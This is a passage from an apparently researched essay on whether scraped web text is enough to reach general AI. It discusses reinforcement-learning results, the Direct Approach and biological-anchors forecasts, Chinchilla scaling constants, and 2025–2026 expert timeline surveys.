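The order of training matters too. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a 1-billion-parameter model that had read only 4 billion tokens. First-attempt success on school mathematics rose from about 2% to about 18%, and success within 32 attempts also rose. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found appeared only when the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions. (Some of the earliest runs failed to improve at all.)

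Results for systems that use tools are more tentative. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions where the first search reveals what to search for next, such as what nationality a film's director is. Given 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100, and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. That could easily be luck, since six coin flips give five or more heads 11% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training had not included, it gained three and lost three.

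*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The engineers cancelled a longer training run as a result, though they note that 30 problems are too few for a general conclusion and that they didn't try ProRL's method.

### What the starting model has to know

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so a researcher who gives it a thousand attempts will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to 90% a step, the model will solve it 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains many of the gains from reinforcement learning this way, with the model already able to do each step but almost never all of them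 in a row.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports some evidence of a deeper change. It identifies 13 internal features whose link with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning but clear by the end. The paper interprets this as a sign that the training built new reasoning behaviour, although a feature can be present but too faint to detect.

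Experiments with invented data avoid much of this ambiguity, because the researchers know what the model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved success on the first attempt but not success within 128 attempts. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, success within 128 attempts rose on those problems and on harder ones.

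The researchers then varied the setting of the problems. The models learned long calculations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and saw only the simplest calculations in another, such as teachers in a school. Later practice failed to transfer the long calculations to the second setting when it made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but succeeded when it made up 1%, even for problems with 20 operations.

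Very few subjects make up 1% of the web, but 1% in this experiment was 100 million tokens, and the web has that much text about many subjects. Zhang and colleagues didn't establish whether a model needs a certain share of the data or a certain amount. If the share matters, the scrape might not provide an adequate start on a rare skill even if it contains 100 million tokens about it.

Knowing every step of a task may also not be enough to complete it. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models that could reliably perform each operation sometimes failed to learn how to combine them, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the operations solved this. Web pages could teach a model each step in designing a bridge but contain too few accounts of the whole process, and more practice alone might not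 make up for that lack.

### What a checker adds

In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning provides problems, a program that checks the answers, and a great deal of computation, but very little new information about the world. Practising proofs, for example, does not teach a model how hard a cyclist grips the handlebars. A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit, so 100 million verdicts contain at most 12.5 megabytes. Error messages contain more, but they describe what happened inside a computer.

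This is encouraging for optimists, because if practice on proofs and programs also makes a model better at medicine or law, the medical and legal facts must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining. The practice would then have helped the model extract information that was already in the scraped data. The computation still matters, since a limited learner can gain usable structure from calculating, as AlphaZero did.

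Critics can reply that prediction alone evidently didn't extract enough, or developers wouldn't need the practice. They can also point out that most work has no automatic checker. No program can determine whether a nurse gave good advice by phone, and finding out may take a month of following the patient. Developers can ask experienced nurses to rate the advice, but then the nurses' judgement enters the training data, and some of it may never have been online. A strong result in medicine would therefore be weaker evidence about the scraped data than a strong result in mathematics, unless the developers disclosed what data they had bought.

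### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton think that checkers for proofs and programs are only a first step. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that what models can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit". Their *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes agents that learn continuously over months or years and get their rewards from the results of their actions. For example, someone would rate a cake recipe after eating the cake, whereas at present a person may rate it after only reading it.

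"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues that a model trained to reason like people will inherit people's mistakes. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might explain it with Newton's mechanics. To find out that the accepted theory is wrong, the model has to make predictions, act and see what happens. This is a strong argument about discovery, but it matters less for reaching ordinary human competence.

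Sutton has since taken a stronger position. He developed the case in a talk that Amii, a Canadian AI institute, published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He also said that they are not a good starting point for later learning, because their training includes nothing that indicates which action is right. Patel replied that imitating people had made models competent enough for reinforcement learning to work.

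The experiments support Patel, at least for tasks done in words. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes does, and Zhang and colleagues' models failed to transfer a skill to a setting that rarely appeared in their pretraining text. Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical data to pretraining increased the later gains from reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the model's size did. Wu and colleagues doubt that current methods could produce advanced reasoning from just any model, and give GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, as an example.

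Even Silver and Sutton's leading example, AlphaProof, began with human knowledge. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems, and it was built on a pretrained language model. It learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

### Why AlphaZero is hard to repeat

AlphaZero is an exception because it learned without any human games. Yue and colleagues contrast its success with the language models they tested, which mostly became more reliable at what they could already do.

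Chess is unusually easy to learn from scratch. A typical position has around 35 legal moves, and two players who move at random will still finish some games with a winner, so AlphaZero had wins and losses to learn from at the start. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token answers. If it chose tokens at random, it would practically never write a correct proof, so the checker would reject everything and the model would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining on text narrows the model's output to answers that at least resemble proofs.

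Chess also has fixed rules that a computer can apply in a fraction of a second. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, played about as well without being given the rules, by learning to predict the results of its own moves. But it still needed millions of games with a clear result. A computer can provide these for chess, but it can't provide the equivalent for most real-life tasks. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. At a minute per attempt, a robot would need about 84 years to try a household task that many times.

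## What forecasters infer about timelines

Anyone who forecasts a date for general intelligence has to assume something about whether scraped data is enough. If it lacks something that nobody can supply, progress will stop below human level however fast computers become. If people can gather the missing data, the date will be later by however long that takes. Goldberg's gap in robot data is a delay of this kind, about 17 years if collection doubles every year. If scraped data is enough, or if practice can make up for what it lacks, the date depends mainly on computing power.

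The best-known quantitative forecasts are close to the last of these views. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* calls useful computing power the most important factor in AI progress and gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the discussion of the paper, its author, Matthew Barnett, said his own central estimate for training such a system with 2023 algorithms was about 10³² FLOP (arithmetic operations).

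A forecast like this also implies something about data. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a common rule for using computing power efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10³² FLOP would then need

D = √(20 × 10³² / 6) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶ tokens,

which is about 60 times the effective stock of public text. Better algorithms could reduce that figure, but the forecast does depend on them, or on new data.

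### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate from a model's loss how close it is to human-level performance. They assume that if an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the human. They then ask how much text the judge has to read before noticing the difference.

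For each token in a scientific paper, an ideal judge compares the probability p that a person would write it with the probability q that the model would. The logarithm of p/q is the evidence that the token provides for a human author. Averaged over human writing, this evidence equals D(p‖q), the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. So when training reduces the loss, it also reduces the average evidence per token that distinguishes human writing from the model's.

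A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.2 nats of evidence. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) One time in ten, the evidence will mislead the judge by the same amount in the other direction, so the average when the judge stops is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats. Human judges are slower than ideal ones, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they are slower by a constant factor s. The expected number of tokens is then

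k = 1.76 s / (L − E),

where L is the model's loss and E is the irreducible loss. Halving the excess doubles the length of text over which the model can pass for a person.

To predict the loss, Barnett and Besiroglu used a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. If D can't grow, the excess can't fall below the third term, even for an infinitely large model.

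### How far the public text would go

Barnett and Besiroglu let the data grow with computing power, so they don't calculate how far the existing text would take a model. Readers can use their formula to calculate this, given values for s and the target length. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the online version, uses a median of 53 for s and bases its target on the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens.

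The constants in the loss formula are in dispute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their constants were quite different. The DeepMind team confirmed the reason, which was that its fitting program had stopped too early. With the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, the two sets of constants give:

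| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E, nats per token | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Excess loss from limited text | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs, model of unlimited size | 57 | 167 |
| Tokens a human judge needs, model of unlimited size | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Tokens a human judge needs, model with 15 trillion parameters | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| Training text needed to reach 5,600 tokens, model of unlimited size | 2,600 trillion tokens | 86 trillion tokens |

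With the original constants, even a model of unlimited size would need almost nine times the stock of text before it could write a convincing scientific paper. The refitted constants, which correct the original curve fit, reduce that requirement by a factor of 30, to less than a third of the stock.

Yet the two formulas barely differ on any loss the experiments could measure. For a very large model trained on 100 billion tokens, they predict 2.00 and 2.01 nats. They differ on how much of that loss is irreducible. The Direct Approach depends on that quantity, which nobody can observe directly. The original experiments also stopped at about 500 billion tokens, so applying either formula to 300 trillion tokens means extrapolating 600-fold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on dividing computing power between model size and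 data is sound, but that advice doesn't depend on the irreducible loss.

The slowdown factor is even less certain. Epoch AI took it from a poll of its own staff, whose estimates ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. That range alone moves the refitted result for an unlimited model from 1,600 tokens, about a quarter of a paper, to 48,000. Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that could narrow the range, in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it.

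### What kind of bound it is

Barnett and Besiroglu describe their distribution for the computing power required as "technically a (soft) upper bound". A program can play superb Go without playing like a person, so imitating people perfectly may be much harder than performing a task well. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimates of the computing power required. But the bound holds only if developers can find enough suitable data to go with the computing power.

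It also requires the loss formula to hold far beyond the tested range and for scientific writing, although DeepMind fitted it to general text. One reader commenting on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's plain-language account of the method, pointed out that the formula doesn't account for data quality. Developers have probably already trained on every scientific paper they can get. Adding other pages might keep reducing the average loss without making the model better at science.

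Barnett simplifies research to writing high-quality papers, because a really good paper must come from a process that includes the other steps of research. But even an ideal judge in this method knows only how likely people are to write each sentence, so it might not be able to tell from the text that a model had invented a plausible measurement. Passing the test would therefore be good evidence that a model can do desk work, but weaker evidence that it can discover something new.

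Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he hoped it would be better than the alternatives. After an update in October 2023, the online version gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that an earlier version gave a median of 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with inputs from a group of experts, and 2065 with inputs from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' inputs implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75% when asked directly.

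### Data in the biological anchors report

The Direct Approach was partly a response to Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the most influential forecast of its time. Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a transformative model by comparison with quantities from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. For the comparisons based on neural networks, her formula was

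training FLOP = F × H × K P^α.

F is the computing power the model uses per "subjective second". CeSIA explains that for a language model, a subjective second is the time it takes to process the three or four words a person reads in a second. K P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters P. H, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds each example lasts.

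Data enter Cotra's formula mostly through H, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a model did well. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word. For a model learning to run a company, it might take years to tell whether a decision was good, so one training example would require years of experience. Cotra considered values of H from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on H, her median estimate of the training compute required ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

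Dividing those totals by her central estimate for F, 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives the amount of experience required. With the shortest horizon, it is 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ words, some 15 times the effective stock of public text. With the longest, it is 10²² seconds, or about 300 trillion years. No collection of text could supply that much, so a model would have to get most of it by practising, probably in simulations that run much faster than real time. The formula counts the computing power needed to process this experience but doesn't limit how much experience is available.

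Cotra also explained why the horizon might be short even for work that seems to need a long one. In her example, developers build a customer-service system by training a model on scraped text, training it further on transcripts of calls, and then improving it using people's ratings. A call lasts several minutes, but much of what the system has to learn is how to write sensible English, which it can learn one word at a time. Starting with scraped data therefore reduces the further training needed. She also saw a case for long horizons, because transformative work might require abilities that evolution had shaped over generations lasting years. According to CeSIA, she gave short horizons a weight of 15%, medium ones 30% and long ones 20%, with the rest going to other approaches.

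Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into the model and got 2030. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from better algorithms, which improved efficiency by about 200% a year rather than the expected 30%. Cotra had said she spent the least time on that part of the model.

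These revisions made the date earlier without settling how much data a general system needs. Astral Codex Ten argues that the horizon matters little to the result, because the very high and very low estimates roughly cancel out. It also rules out a horizon of seconds, because METR's tests show models already handling much longer tasks. But METR measures how long people take to do the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples the model has to learn from. A model could learn to complete a day-long task from much shorter examples, which would be a reason to favour her short horizons.

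### "But one internet"

Sutskever gave the best-known warning about limited data in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said pretraining as people knew it would end because computing power keeps growing but data does not, as "we have but one internet". He compared the data to fossil fuel and mentioned agents, synthetic data and using more computing power when a model answers as possible successors to pretraining.

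A year later he was more concerned with how models learn. He complained to Patel that models generalize far worse than people, which would be a problem even if the internet were ten times larger. He thought a system that could learn as well as a person was perhaps 5 to 20 years away. In a forecast, this is the time researchers need to find a better learning method, and collecting more data would not necessarily shorten it.

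Developers have meanwhile tried to get more from the data they have, most simply by repeating it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023, as Villalobos and colleagues describe, that repeating text or adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. Repetition could at most match the effect of having 3 to 15 times as much data. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes a fivefold gain from repetition. In the Direct Approach, five times as much data lets an unlimited model pass for a person over a text only 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

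Synthetic data have had mixed results. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that the models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data and then deteriorated badly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that keeping the original data and adding the synthetic text to it could prevent this. Microsoft's phi-4, also from 2024, was more encouraging. It has only 14 billion parameters and learned largely from text written by other models, much of it by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, but was far worse at recalling facts. One would expect this if synthetic text mainly helps a model extract and use what its sources contain.

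Reinforcement learning has probably done more to keep progress going. Astral Codex Ten finds only two sharp changes in the trends since about 2010. The second came around 2024, when the length of tasks that models can complete began to rise faster. It attributes this to models using more computing power while answering, which developers train them to do largely by rewarding successful attempts. The change came just as Sutskever was warning about the end of pretraining, so a shortage of text evidently need not slow progress immediately. But forecasters who extend the trend to all desk work assume that progress will be as fast on tasks where computers can't check the answers.

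### What surveys ask

Surveys are an indirect guide because their questions aren't about scraped data. In a 2025 survey for a report on the future of AI research by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence, Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. The Decoder reports that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America.

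The phrase "current AI approaches" covers reinforcement learning, robotics and models trained on video, although people often cite this result as a verdict on language models alone. A researcher could answer "unlikely" because the data lack something, because today's networks learn too inefficiently, or because computing power will become too expensive. LeCun's answer would also be the answer of someone who thinks the web contains everything necessary but that a new kind of learner is needed to extract it. The survey also predates the results of 2026.

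The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more precise question, which the institute put to its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. The institute asked them for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

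The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive at all. If it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because the dates assume that AGI arrives, the experts' answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. These forecasts are about general intelligence in the narrow sense, but at a much higher standard than an ordinary person's ability, so the dates may be too late for human-level intelligence.

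Neither survey separately measures whether forecasters think scraped data are sufficient. The institute's definition covers any commercial system, whatever its developers trained it on. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 may therefore be counting on developers to buy expert work and give the system billions of hours of practice, while one who expects it in 2065 may think the data are adequate but cost is the obstacle.

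The panel has also been too cautious about near-term progress. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.
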